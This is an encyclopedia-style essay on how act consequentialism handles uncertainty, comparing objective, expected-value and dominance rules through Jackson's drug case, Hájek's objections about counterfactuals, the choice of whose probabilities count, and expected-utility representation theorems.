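# Objective, expected-value and dominance rules in act consequentialism

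## The choice problem and the three rules

Act consequentialism is the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the other acts open to the agent. Its best-known form is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted pleasure as the only good and pain as the only evil. Later consequentialists have added other goods, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. The problem of how to choose under uncertainty arises whichever view of the good is correct.

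On the traditional version of the theory, as Portmore describes it in *Consequentialism*, an act is permissible exactly when, and because, no available alternative has a better outcome from the impersonal point of view. If several acts tie for best, the agent may choose any of them. If two outcomes can't be ranked against each other, either act may be permissible, as long as no alternative has a better outcome. The comparison covers only acts available to the agent. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains that she must bring about a world at least as good as any other she could have brought about at the time, but does no wrong by falling short of the best world imaginable.

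An agent who knows where each act will lead can apply this directly. Most agents do not know, and for them "no better outcome" could mean that no alternative would in fact turn out better, that no alternative has a better average outcome when weighted by probability, or that no alternative beats the act across all the ways the world might be. Persson (2008) notes in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do* that G. E. Moore considered both actual and expected value early in the twentieth century and preferred actual value. A consequentialist can reject the claim that only actual consequences count and keep the rest of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists that claim as one of eleven that make up classic utilitarianism, most of them logically independent of one another.

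### Acts, states and outcomes

Eggleston describes a choice as a list of acts, each paired with the world that would result from it. The agent ranks the worlds, and the right act is the one that leads to the highest-ranked world. An agent who is uncertain cannot pair each act with a single world, because she does not know which of several worlds it would produce. Decision theorists therefore use a table. Each row is an act the agent can choose, and each column is a state, a way the world may be that the choice does not affect. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state, usually with a number for its value. The set of all states is the state space, and the probabilities the agent assigns to the states before any new evidence arrives are her prior.

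A state must be something the choice does not affect. For a doctor choosing a drug, the patient's blood type can serve as a state because no prescription will alter it, but "the patient recovers" cannot, because recovery depends on the drug. The table also assumes that an act and a state together fix a single outcome. This may fail if the world is indeterministic, since there may then be no fact about how an act would turn out, only probabilities of different outcomes, as PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* notes.

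### The drug table

The most discussed example in this literature comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Donald Regan had published a version of the same problem in 1980.

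Jill doesn't know which of two types of patient John is, so a table of her options has two columns, one for each type. Half of all patients with John's symptoms are of type 1, whom B cures and C kills. The other half are of type 2, whom C cures and B kills. A fourth drug, D, which is not in Jackson's original case, gives every patient some relief, but a little less than A does. A complete cure counts as 100 and death as 0.

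| Act | Patient type 1 (probability 0.5) | Patient type 2 (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Drug D | 70 | 70 | 70 |

These figures make the risky drugs look better than they should for a skin complaint, because on a scale that runs down to death, relief from a rash surely belongs well above 80. Raising the figures for A and D would not change any verdict below, provided that A stays above D and both stay under 100.

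The objective rule makes an act right if and only if no alternative would in fact have a better outcome. If John is of type 1, only B is right, and if he is of type 2, only C is right. Drug A comes second in both columns, so Jill can be certain that prescribing it is wrong by this rule, even without knowing John's type. Some writers call the rule "actualism". That word also names a view in a different debate, about whether an agent's own future failings count in what she ought to do now, but it does not have that meaning here. Zimmerman discusses that debate in a separate chapter of *Living with Uncertainty*.

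The expected-value rule makes an act right if and only if no alternative has a higher probability-weighted average value. For an act *a*, with a probability *p(s)* for each state *s* and a value *v(a, s)* for each outcome, the average is

EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *v(a, s)*, summed over all the states.

For drug B this gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and the same for C. A scores 80 and D scores 70, so Jill ought to prescribe A. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, warns that an act's expected value is not the amount of value anybody expects it to have. Nobody who prescribes B expects 50, since the patient will get either 100 or 0. In Feldman's own version of the case, the safe drug is worth 75 and each risky drug either 100 or −100, so the safe drug has the higher expected value, 75 against 0.

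The dominance rule permits every act that no available act dominates. One act dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and it strictly dominates when it is better in every state. Drug A strictly dominates D, with 80 against 70 for both types of patient, so the rule excludes D. Of the remaining three drugs, B is best for type 1 and worst for type 2, while C is worst for type 1 and best for type 2. None of the three dominates another, so Jill may prescribe A, B or C. The rule doesn't depend on probabilities, so it would still permit C if 99 patients in 100 were of type 1.

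The same pattern arises outside medicine. PhilPapers describes a bet on a die hidden under a cup. The player may pay six dollars to have the cup lifted, and she wins twelve if the die shows a six, which it does. The objective rule requires her to pay, because she would double her money. The expected-value rule requires her to keep her six dollars, because a one-in-six chance of twelve dollars is worth only two. The dominance rule permits either choice, because paying is better if the die shows a six and worse if it does not.

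The expected-value rule must also specify which probabilities to use. In Zimmerman's variant of Jackson's case, drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her points to C. A rule based on the facts selects A, one based on Jill's beliefs selects B, and one based on her evidence selects C. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, though he would have seen it had he paid attention. He did nothing wrong if only the consequences he foresaw count, but he acted wrongly if foreseeable consequences count.

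Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes the agent's beliefs about her situation, her probabilities and her values. For each, a theory can use either what the agent actually has or what it would be reasonable for her to have. Mason uses the reasonable version of all three, because otherwise a crazy belief could make an act right. On that reading, the 0.5 in the drug table is the probability that a competent physician would assign after reading what Jill has read. Mason calls the family of views that includes the expected-value rule "prospectivism". Portmore's term is "subjective consequentialism", which can wrongly suggest that any belief counts, however unreasonable.

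### Standard of right action and decision procedure

A standard of right action specifies what makes an act right, whether or not the agent can apply it. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. It is consistent to accept a standard and use a decision procedure that does not apply it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares investment, where total return determines how good a purchase is, but most buyers may do best to choose an index fund and stop calculating. The classic utilitarians held a similar view about morality. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every judgment, and Sidgwick thought that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the standard.

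To show how far a principle differs from a procedure, Feldman writes out the procedure that the expected-value rule seems to suggest. The agent lists her alternatives. For each one, she lists every possible outcome with its value and probability, multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products. She then acts on the alternative with the highest total. The rule itself only states a condition that right acts meet, and an agent might meet it by habit, by instinct or by following advice. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes Peter Railton as holding that which method works best is an empirical question, and finds that Jackson agrees. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a procedure that relies mainly on moral rules.

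Each of the three rules can therefore serve at either level, and it is common to use different rules at the two levels. Feldman describes a view that keeps actual value as the standard and adds expected-value reasoning as the procedure. On this view, Jill acts wrongly when she calculates expected value and prescribes A. Its defenders reply that she at least does not deserve blame.

That reply depends on a second distinction, between a right act and a blameless one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but consider her blameless, because her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash. An act can also be right but blameworthy. Zimmerman imagines Jill throwing a cloth over the drugs and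 picking one at random. If she picks the best one, her act is right under the objective rule, but hardly anyone would excuse the way she chose it.

The three rules conflict only if they are all read as standards of right action in the same sense of "right". W. D. Ross wrote in 1939 that many quarrels about right and wrong arise because one party has objective rightness in mind and the other subjective rightness. Zimmerman objects that this distinction does not help a person who has to act. In his example, Jill asks a well-informed friend which drug to give, and the friend tells her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Jill complains that she wanted to know which of these obligations counts. Mason is readier to grant that "ought" has several legitimate uses, but she too thinks that one account of moral rightness is better than the others. Two of the rules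 can belong to one theory if one is the standard of right action and the other is a procedure for deciding what to do. Whether a standard must be something the agent can use is a separate dispute.

### The designer, the machine and the assessor

Suppose a machine takes over Jill's job. Three parties now look at the same table with different knowledge. The designer must decide before release how the machine will choose. She knows that the two types of patient are equally common, but nothing more about any individual. If the machine is to give every patient the same drug, then under the expected-value rule she should make it prescribe A.

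The machine acts later, with a particular patient in front of it, and may have evidence that the designer lacked. In Mason's version of the story, Jill discovers afterwards that blood type determines which drug is the cure. If the machine could learn in time that John's blood was type 1, the expected value of B would be 100 and that of A would still be 80, so the expected-value rule would require B. The rule and the values of the outcomes would be unchanged, and the designer's figure of 80 for the best drug was correct on the evidence she had.

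The assessor judges the choice afterward, knowing how things turned out. Suppose the machine had no blood test and prescribed A, and John turns out to be type 1. The assessor can say that B would have been the right drug, and also that the machine prescribed correctly. Mason finds both remarks natural, the first from someone who wants to learn from the case and the second from someone judging how rationally the prescriber chose. *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, defends the second kind of judgment with the example of a patient who can accept ten minutes of certain pain or a one-in-ten risk of twenty. The risk is the better choice because it averages two minutes of pain rather than ten. It remains the better choice even if the patient suffers the twenty minutes, because the point of assessing a decision is to improve the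 next one. Jackson insists on the agent's position at the moment of action. In a passage that Heydari Fard quotes, he writes that we must use "what is available to us at the time".

People with different evidence can share it. Mason imagines a knowledgeable colleague telling Jill that she should prescribe B. Jill would ask what the colleague knows, rather than reply that the claim is false because her own evidence favours A. Once she knew it too, her expected values would change.

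Such changes of standpoint affect the three rules differently. The objective rule gives the same verdict for the designer, the machine and the assessor, though often only the assessor can know it. The expected-value rule's verdict changes with the evidence. The dominance rule's verdict does not depend on the probabilities and changes only when a column is added or removed. Once a blood test has ruled out type 2, B beats every other drug in the one remaining column, so the rule excludes A, C and D. Adding a column can instead make an excluded drug permissible. D was the only drug excluded in the original table, but if a third type of patient reacted badly to A and tolerated D, A would no longer dominate D, and D would be permissible.

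## The objective rule: the act with the best actual outcome

When Jill gives John drug A, the objective rule counts her act as right only if its outcome is at least as good as the outcome each of the other drugs would have had. Only one of these outcomes happened, so the comparison relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if she had acted differently. For example, if John is of type 1, her choice of A is wrong because the counterfactual "If Jill had given drug B, John would have been cured" is true.

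### From Moore to Feldman

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) defined a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. A permissible act need only cause no less good than any alternative. To call an act a duty, he thought, is to claim that it is unique in value. This cannot mean that the act is the only good thing in the world, or the best thing in it, because the same would then be true of every other dutiful act. He concluded that it means the whole world will be better if the agent does this act than if she does anything else. An act that is admirable in itself can therefore be wrong because of its effects.

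Moore acknowledged that to apply this definition, a person would have to know all the effects of the act throughout an infinite future, the value of each, and the same information about every alternative. He concluded that ethics cannot supply a list of duties and can at best show which of a few familiar alternatives is better, but he kept the definition. He also counted as an alternative any act that no known cause would prevent if the idea of it occurred to the agent. On this view, if a drug that would cure John overnight stood unnoticed in Jill's cupboard, prescribing it was one of her alternatives, even though she never thought of it.

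J. J. C. Smart defended act utilitarianism in the 1950s, when rule utilitarianism emerged as a distinct rival. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) held that we test individual acts by their consequences, and that rules such as "keep promises" are rules of thumb that save us from estimating probable consequences at every step. His half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, describes an agent who knows for certain the total consequences of two acts. She first judges which consequences are better and then commends the act that leads to them. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives the theory's single rule as "maximize probable benefit". The two formulations give different answers in Jill's case, because A has the highest probable benefit but never the best consequences. They are compatible if the first is a standard of right action and the second is a decision procedure.

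In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) came to the rule from a different problem. A man who visited his sick daughter only after working out that the visit would promote the general good would seem estranged from her, and critics had argued that a moral theory with this effect defeats itself. Railton replied that consequentialism, properly understood, need not have this effect. He distinguished objective consequentialism, a standard for judging acts and lives by the good they in fact produce, from subjective consequentialism, by which he meant the habit of deliberating with that good in view. An agent can be committed to meeting the objective standard without using it to deliberate, so the father may go because he loves his daughter. If stopping to calculate would make him a worse father and do no good elsewhere, the objective standard counts against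 calculating.

This answers an objection to the objective rule but gives no reason to prefer it to the expected-value rule, because the father could also meet an expected-value standard without working anything out.

*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum, 2025) recounts that in 1980 Fred Feldman gave the name "Principle of Moral Harmony" to an idea consequentialists had long taken for granted. The principle holds that right acts are those that together lead to the best world moral agents can jointly bring about. The objective rule does not guarantee this. Suppose two nurses each control a valve. If both open their valves, the patient recovers fully, with a value of 10. If neither does, he stays as he is, at 6, and if only one does, he dies, at 0. Now suppose neither nurse opens her valve. Each acted rightly under the objective rule, because the patient would have died if she alone had opened hers,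 but together they could have cured him. Baum tries to repair the theory for many such cases by extending it to several agents at once, and argues that the cases he cannot repair are no reason to abandon it.

### The case for the rule

Before prescribing, Jill may order a blood test. The test does not change which drug would cure John. On the objective rule, she orders it because one of the drugs is already the right one and she does not know which. The expected-value rule recommends the test too. A reliable test with no downsides would let her prescribe the cure whichever type John is, so testing first has an expected value of 100, against 80 for prescribing A at once. The test is therefore worth ordering if its downsides reduce that value by less than 20. The rules differ over what the test achieves. On the expected-value rule, it makes a different act right by giving Jill new evidence,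 whereas on the objective rule it shows her which act was right all along. The objective rule's account is closer to how people usually describe an inquiry.

Deference to advisers works in much the same way. If a colleague knows that John is of type 1 and Jill asks what she should prescribe, the colleague will answer "B". That answer is true under the objective rule. If "should" depended on Jill's evidence when she asked, the true answer would be "A", which no sensible colleague would give. Mason's point that evidence can be shared explains why Jill should prescribe B once she has heard the advice, but it explains why the advice was already true when given only if the evidence that counts includes what the colleague knows. A defender of the expected-value rule can allow that, but must then decide whose knowledge to include.

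The argument from regret comes from Moore. We think it a pity when a man fails to do a better act, even if he could not have been expected to think of it. Moore thought it contradictory to say that it was a pity that a man did his duty. So if it is a pity that Jill gave John drug A, giving it was not her duty. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a person can regret losing a sensible bet without thinking that she should have bet differently. Jill can even predict her regret, since A is never the best drug, yet it is still sensible for her to prescribe it.

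Many people find it harsh to call Jill's choice wrong. Moore replied by separating wrongness from blame, and he accepted that a lucky gambler may deserve the strongest condemnation for an act that was right. He also allowed that we may be justified in telling someone beforehand that he ought to take the most promising course, even if that claim later proves untrue. These replies don't address the objection that the rule cannot guide action, which is one of the two main objections Rosenqvist (2020) tries to answer in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*.

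### Hájek's objection

Most critics of the objective rule have complained that nobody can know what it requires. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2024) argues that there is often no fact about what it requires. He starts with the usual wording, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. Suppose a man could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and he helps her. Going to the pub then has no consequences, because he never went. Helping her is the only act with any consequences, so it trivially has both the best and the worst. To make sense, the rule has to compare the consequences each act would have if the man performed it.

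Suppose that the world is chancy, so that the laws of nature and the present state of things leave some later events open. If the man had gone to the pub, someone might have tossed a coin afterwards. Hájek thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way. He illustrates this with David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which he does not accept. On Lewis's account, "if he had gone to the pub, the coin would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which he goes. The coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others.

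One coin toss rarely matters much, but the effects of small differences in what people do can grow. A slight delay can change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which child is born and who that child's descendants are. The objective rule counts all the consequences of an act, perhaps until the end of history. The man's act can therefore be right or wrong only if there is a truth about how a vast number of chance events would have turned out had he gone to the pub, and about the joys and sorrows of people who never existed, and Hájek finds it incredible that there is such a truth.

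Even if the laws and a complete state of the world fix everything that follows, "he goes to the pub" does not pick out one definite outcome, because it does not describe a complete state of the world. The man could have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and it is not true of either moment that he would have arrived then. If small differences in timing change who is born, some of these arrivals might lead to a future full of saints and others to a future full of tyrants. A consequentialist could tolerate this range if every future in it were worse than the actual one, because helping the old lady would then still be the right act. Hájek replies that some of these futures are better than the actual one and some are worse.

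Even an exact arrival time would not be enough to determine the outcome, because under deterministic laws the outcome depends on the state of the whole world, and one man's movements are a tiny part of it. Hilary Greaves holds that under determinism there is a fact about which world would result from a sufficiently precisely described act. Her view can be supported by how we ordinarily think about bets. If a person declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, we say that she would have won had she accepted, because we hold the toss fixed and change only the bet. Hájek answers that an act disturbs its surroundings at the speed of light, so less stays fixed than we suppose. Under determinism, a different act would also require either a breach of the laws or a different past reaching back to the Big Bang, and either change could happen in many ways.

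This last step is the easiest to resist, because the judgment about the bet is very hard to give up. The drug table depends on the same kind of judgment, that John's blood type would have been the same whichever drug Jill had prescribed. That assumption looks safe for the next few weeks of John's life. Hájek's argument is strongest over the long run, where the objective rule depends on far more than John's blood type staying the same.

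Hájek then grants, for the sake of argument, that there is a fact about where each exactly described act would lead. The usual worry, that we don't know most long-run consequences, would still apply. He imagines God revealing that arriving at 17 milliseconds leads to the good future and arriving at 18 leads to the bad one. The man still cannot use this information, because nobody can time an arrival to the millisecond. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and thinks it is worse than ignorance, because knowledge would not fix it.

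Clumsiness creates a dilemma for the objective rule about what counts as an act. The man can choose a loosely described act, such as going to the pub, but it has no single outcome. An exactly described act may have a single outcome, but he cannot choose it over very similar acts. Hájek denies that any level of detail in between would work. The man can perhaps choose to arrive within a particular second but not within a particular tenth of a second, and even arrivals within the same tenth can lead to very different futures.

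### Whether the missing facts exist

One reply uses Robert Stalnaker's theory that there is always exactly one closest world in which the man goes to the pub, but that it is indeterminate which world this is. The claim that the coin would have landed heads is then indeterminate rather than false. This does little to help the objective rule. Hájek points out that if most statements about long-run outcomes are indeterminate, so are most comparisons between acts, and consequentialists would have to say that it is indeterminate whether giving to Oxfam is better than going on a killing spree.

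A bolder reply is that the facts exist but we cannot know them. Hájek calls this view "counterfactism" and traces its central claim from the Molinists, followers of the theologian Luis de Molina, to present-day philosophers such as John Hawthorne and Sarah Moss. The claim is that for any act nobody performed, there is one complete history that would have followed, and that this is a basic fact. Its defenders can argue that counterfactuals are like predictions. If "this coin will land heads" may be true now, even though the toss is a matter of chance, then "it would have landed heads" may be true of a coin that was never tossed.

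Hájek answers that we can wait and see whether a prediction comes true, and an ordinary event then makes it true or false. An untossed coin never lands, so no ordinary event could settle how it would have landed. The view also requires a separate basic fact for every way things might have gone differently. He adds that most philosophers think the truth of a counterfactual depends partly on the context in which someone utters it, such as what is salient in the conversation. If so, the rightness of an act would also depend on the conversation, which is hard to believe.

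Someone who accepts counterfactism can keep the objective rule unchanged. But she cannot observe the facts that determine which act is right under the rule, so she must rely on how likely each outcome would have been. In practice, this is close to the second repair Hájek proposes.

### Three repairs

Hájek's first repair is to count only short-term consequences, described without much detail. If the man helps the old lady, she will be happier for a few minutes, no matter exactly when he takes her arm. The repair also suits Jill's case, since John's recovery does not depend on who is born next century. Hájek suspects that even such modest counterfactuals are false, because the old lady might fall or have a heart attack, but he admits that this view is unusual, and his argument does not rely on it.

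He objects to the repair with a different example. A psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that the device will destroy the world at once if the coin lands heads. The consequences are immediate and need no detailed description, but it is still not true that billions of people would die if the psychopath connected the device, since they might not. The repaired rule therefore fails to explain why connecting it is wrong. A consequentialist can reply that everyone would certainly be exposed to a terrible risk, which is itself bad. But this reply accounts only for the badness of the risk, not for the deaths that might follow. The repair also drops the later consequences that Moore thought any duty must take into account.

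The second repair replaces "would" with objective probabilities, or chances, which belong to the world and do not depend on anyone's beliefs. The value of an act *a* becomes

V(*a*) = Σ *ch(o | a)* × *v(o)*, summed over all possible outcomes,

where *ch(o | a)* is the chance, at the time of choice, of outcome *o* given that the agent does *a*. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but there can still be chances of various outcomes given that act. Connecting the doomsday device has a one-half chance of killing billions, so the repaired rule condemns it. Clumsiness matters much less, because the chance of heads is one half whoever tosses the coin and however high they toss it. Hájek compares the ranking of acts to a board of pegs through which balls drop into bins. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but if you release the balls further to the left, the whole pile shifts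 to the left.

Hájek concedes that this stability is harder to establish for the remote effects of ordinary acts than for coins. He also assumes that every proposition the theory needs has a chance. A reader who doubts that there is a truth about which tyrants would be born next century if the man had gone to the pub may also doubt that their births would have definite chances. His partial answer is that the rule needs only comparisons between chances, which may exist even where exact figures do not.

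This repair keeps the best-informed adviser's verdict where the only uncertainty is about settled facts, and changes it where the outcome still depends on chance. In the bet on the hidden die, the die has already landed on six. On the usual view that settled facts have a chance of one, the player is certain to win and should pay. If the die had not yet been rolled, her chance of winning would be one in six, and she should refuse. Jill's case is like the bet on the hidden die because John's type is already settled. If he is of type 1, drug B has the highest value, as it does under the original objective rule.

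Hájek's third repair uses the agent's own probabilities, or those that her evidence supports, and arrives at the expected-value rule. Hájek does not let just any consistent set of beliefs determine what is right. He links belief to chance through Lewis's Principal Principle, which he writes in simplified form as

*C(A | ch(A) = x) = x*.

Here *C* is a rational agent's degree of belief and *ch* is objective chance. If she knows the chance of heads is one half, she should believe in heads to degree one half. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average over the possible chances. Sometimes her evidence will be too thin to rank two acts, and Hájek accepts that there may then be no fact about which one she ought to do. He favours both probabilistic repairs, the second for objective rightness and the third for subjective rightness. The case from information and advice gives a reason to keep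 the second as well as the third.

### What logs and reruns can establish

Suppose that a machine prescribed drug A for John, and an assessor has its complete log and a simulation of the clinic. The log records the machine's input, the drugs it compared, the one it chose and how John fared. For the drugs it did not choose, the log contains at most the machine's predictions. If the log also records that John is of type 1, and trials have shown that drug B cures such patients, the assessor can conclude from the log and the trials together that B would have cured him.

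Rerunning the software can partly solve the problem of loosely described acts. The assessor can restore its recorded state and change a single command while keeping the timing exactly the same. No human agent can repeat an act so precisely. But the simulation contains only what its builders put into it, and Hájek's argument also requires the rest of the world. Even with a perfect copy of the machine, the assessor would not know how a real patient's body would have responded.

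Chance also limits what she can learn from the simulation. If it draws random numbers, she can fix them and get one definite result for drug B, but nothing shows that the real world would have followed that sequence. Suppose she runs it a thousand times with different random numbers and B cures John in 900 of the runs. She has estimated his chance of a cure at 0.9, provided that the simulation is accurate. Hájek's second repair calls for this kind of figure, but it does not establish that B would have cured John. If B cures him in every run, and still does after reasonable changes to the model, she has much better grounds for saying that it would have.

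It is also easier to show that the machine chose wrongly than that it chose rightly. Under the objective rule, its choice was wrong if even one alternative would have had a better outcome. To show that the choice was right, the assessor would have to show that no alternative would have had a better outcome, including drugs that the machine never evaluated and that do not appear in its log. She would also have to decide when to stop counting consequences. Eggleston observes that Plato's dialogues still please or displease students, so the exact moral value of acts performed more than two thousand years ago is still changing. If the assessor stops after a month, she can reach a verdict on John's health over that month, but a later consequence could still reverse the verdict on the act as a whole.

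## The expected-value rule: outcomes weighted by probability

Jill has to prescribe a drug before anyone can know how John will fare. To apply the expected-value rule, she needs only the value of each outcome and the probability of each state, both of which she can estimate beforehand. The formula EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *v(a, s)* combines them into a probability-weighted average for each drug, and under the rule she should prescribe the drug with the highest average.

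### When drug A is best

Let *p* be the probability that John is of type 1. Drug A scores 80 whatever *p* is, B scores 100*p*, and C scores 100(1 − *p*). B beats A only if *p* is above 0.8, and C beats A only if *p* is below 0.2. Between those figures, A is the only right choice. At exactly 0.8 Jill may prescribe either A or B, and at exactly 0.2 either A or C. D always scores 70, so it is never right.

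The drug most likely to be best for John is not always the right one. If *p* is 0.7, that drug is B, but A has the higher expected value, 80 to B's 70. Jill would gain 20 points by switching from A to B if John is of type 1 and lose 80 if he is of type 2, so switching raises the expected value only if type 1 is more than four times as likely as type 2.

The size of the gaps between outcomes therefore matters as well as their order. If drug A's relief were worth 40 rather than 80, and D's a little less than that, Jill would still rank a cure first, relief second and death last, but at even odds B and C would each have an expected value of 50, compared with 40 for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that expected utility theory usually measures outcomes on a linear scale, where the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Jill could double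 every figure in the table, or add seven to each, and the drugs would keep the same ranking. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reports that Zimmerman sets a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40 and death at −100. On his figures, the safe drug has the highest expected value for any *p* between about 0.07 and 0.93.

### Whose probabilities count

With ranges as wide as these, a rough estimate of *p* is often enough. But people can estimate it very differently, and then the verdict depends on whose probabilities the rule uses. Suppose half of all patients are of each type, and Jill runs two independent tests, each of which correctly identifies the type of 70 patients in 100. Both results indicate type 1, but John is type 2. Of every 58 patients with two such results, 49 are type 1, so the evidence supports a *p* of about 0.84. A reasonable physician who has never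 learned to combine test results might stay at 0.7. Jill misreads both reports and becomes 90 per cent sure that John is type 2, so her own *p* is 0.1.

| Source of the probability | *p* | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Right drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill's own credence | 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 90 | C |
| What her evidence supports | 0.84 | 80 | 84 | 16 | B |
| A reasonable physician's estimate | 0.7 | 80 | 70 | 30 | A |
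| Objective chance | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 | C |

A credence is a person's actual degree of belief. Jackson starts from what the agent herself believes, although Mason is unsure whether he means the probabilities Jill does assign or the ones she rationally should. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) also uses the objective-chance version, Hájek's second repair, weighting consequences by the "true probability (according to the universe)" that they will follow. John's type is already settled, so this version agrees with the objective rule and selects C. Jill's credences also select C, but only because her misreading happened to cancel the tests' mistake.

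That luck illustrates the problem Mason saw with relying on actual beliefs, that a careless enough reading can make any drug right. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) raises this objection to the simpler view that an act is right if the agent believes it best suits her situation. He adds that this view makes conscientious inquiry pointless, since the agent already knows what she believes. This second objection does not apply to credences, because an agent who is unsure of John's type can calculate from her own credences that a test would help.

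Zimmerman thinks the available evidence fixes the probabilities. In his version of Jill's problem, a doctor driving to a patient can choose between three roads. She knows that the first takes 30 minutes. One of the others takes 25 minutes and roadworks make the other take two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. On his view, she ought to take the 30-minute road because the probabilities favour it, whatever she believes the probabilities to be. Zimmerman leaves open what makes evidence "available" to a person.

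In a review of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty*, Clayton Littlejohn raises a problem about this gap. A doctor has a safe drug worth 40 and two others, one of which cures (80) while the other kills (−200). Her old statistics professor will tell her which drug cures if she can work out a certain probability. If she gets it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. She answers correctly, and he names a drug. The facts she has imply that her answer is right, so an ideal reasoner would give the patient that drug. A doctor who is bad at arithmetic would be reckless to do so. On these figures, she should give the drug he named only if she is more than about 71 per cent sure of her answer. Zimmerman could count her record at arithmetic as part of her evidence, but Littlejohn points out that many people have little evidence of that kind and differ widely in their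 confidence.

Mason's version handles such cases more easily, because a reasonable agent need not have exceptional powers of reasoning. But the standard is vague, as Mason accepts. Whether Jill should prescribe A or B in the table depends on whether a reasonable physician can combine two test results.

Zimmerman also goes further than the others by averaging over uncertainty about value. The result, as Smith describes it, is "expectable value". If Jill's evidence made it equally likely that relief is worth 60 or 80, drug A would have an expectable value of 70. Littlejohn worries about a father with badly mistaken values. The father refuses a vaccine for his daughter because it also protects against a sexually transmitted virus, and he wants the risk of infection to deter her from sex. If his outlook counts as his evidence about value, his refusal might be right on this view.

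### Why maximise an average?

Drug B will give John either 100 or 0, so it is not obvious why Jill should care that its average is 50. One answer appeals to the long run. Suppose a clinic gives B to 10,000 patients, each with an independent and even chance of being either type. By the law of large numbers, their average outcome will almost certainly be close to 50, with about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 49 and 51. If the clinic gives them A, the average is 80. A clinic that wants the best total should therefore choose the drug with the higher expected value.

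The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to this argument. People make some decisions, such as whom to marry, only once or a few times. Trials may not be independent. One failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria spread. The value of the gains may not add up, since ten prizes of a million dollars are not worth ten times as much to the winner as one. Even a very long run makes an average near the expected value only highly probable, not certain. The argument works well for someone who sets a policy for many similar patients and cares about the total, but it gives Jill little reason to maximise expected value for John alone.

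The other answer uses a representation theorem and does not depend on repetition. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some numerical scale. The numbers on that scale are called utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of prizes with known probabilities, and its proof is easy to follow in Jill's case.

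Suppose Jill can rank any two lotteries, and her rankings never run in a circle. The continuity axiom implies that she finds some gamble between a cure and death exactly as good as certain relief. Putting relief at 80 means that this gamble gives a 0.8 chance of a cure. By the independence axiom, she can replace relief with that gamble in any lottery without changing how good the lottery is. If a drug has a 0.3 chance of a cure, a 0.5 chance of relief and a 0.2 chance of death, this replacement gives a lottery with a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 chance of a cure and a 0.3 chance of death. Every drug can be reduced to a single chance of a cure in this way, and she should prefer the drug with the highest chance. A reduces to 0.8, and B and C to 0.5.

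Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences. If Jill would rather stake a prize on John's being of type 1 than on his being of type 2, she regards type 1 as more likely. Savage showed that enough preferences of this sort determine a unique set of probabilities, but he had to assume that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. Critics doubt that any act could bring everyone total bliss even in states where a meteor wipes out humanity. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey worked with preferences among propositions instead. Their axioms allow the same preferences to fit more than one set of probabilities, and these sets can differ on which of two events is more likely.

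These theorems do not prove that reason requires the axioms. They also do not prove that a person who can be described as maximising expected utility really has the probabilities and utilities in that description, since a different description may fit her preferences equally well. A moral theorist can avoid the second problem by applying the axioms to permissible acts rather than to anyone's psychology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* does. It then follows that the permissible acts are those that maximise the expectation of some utility function.

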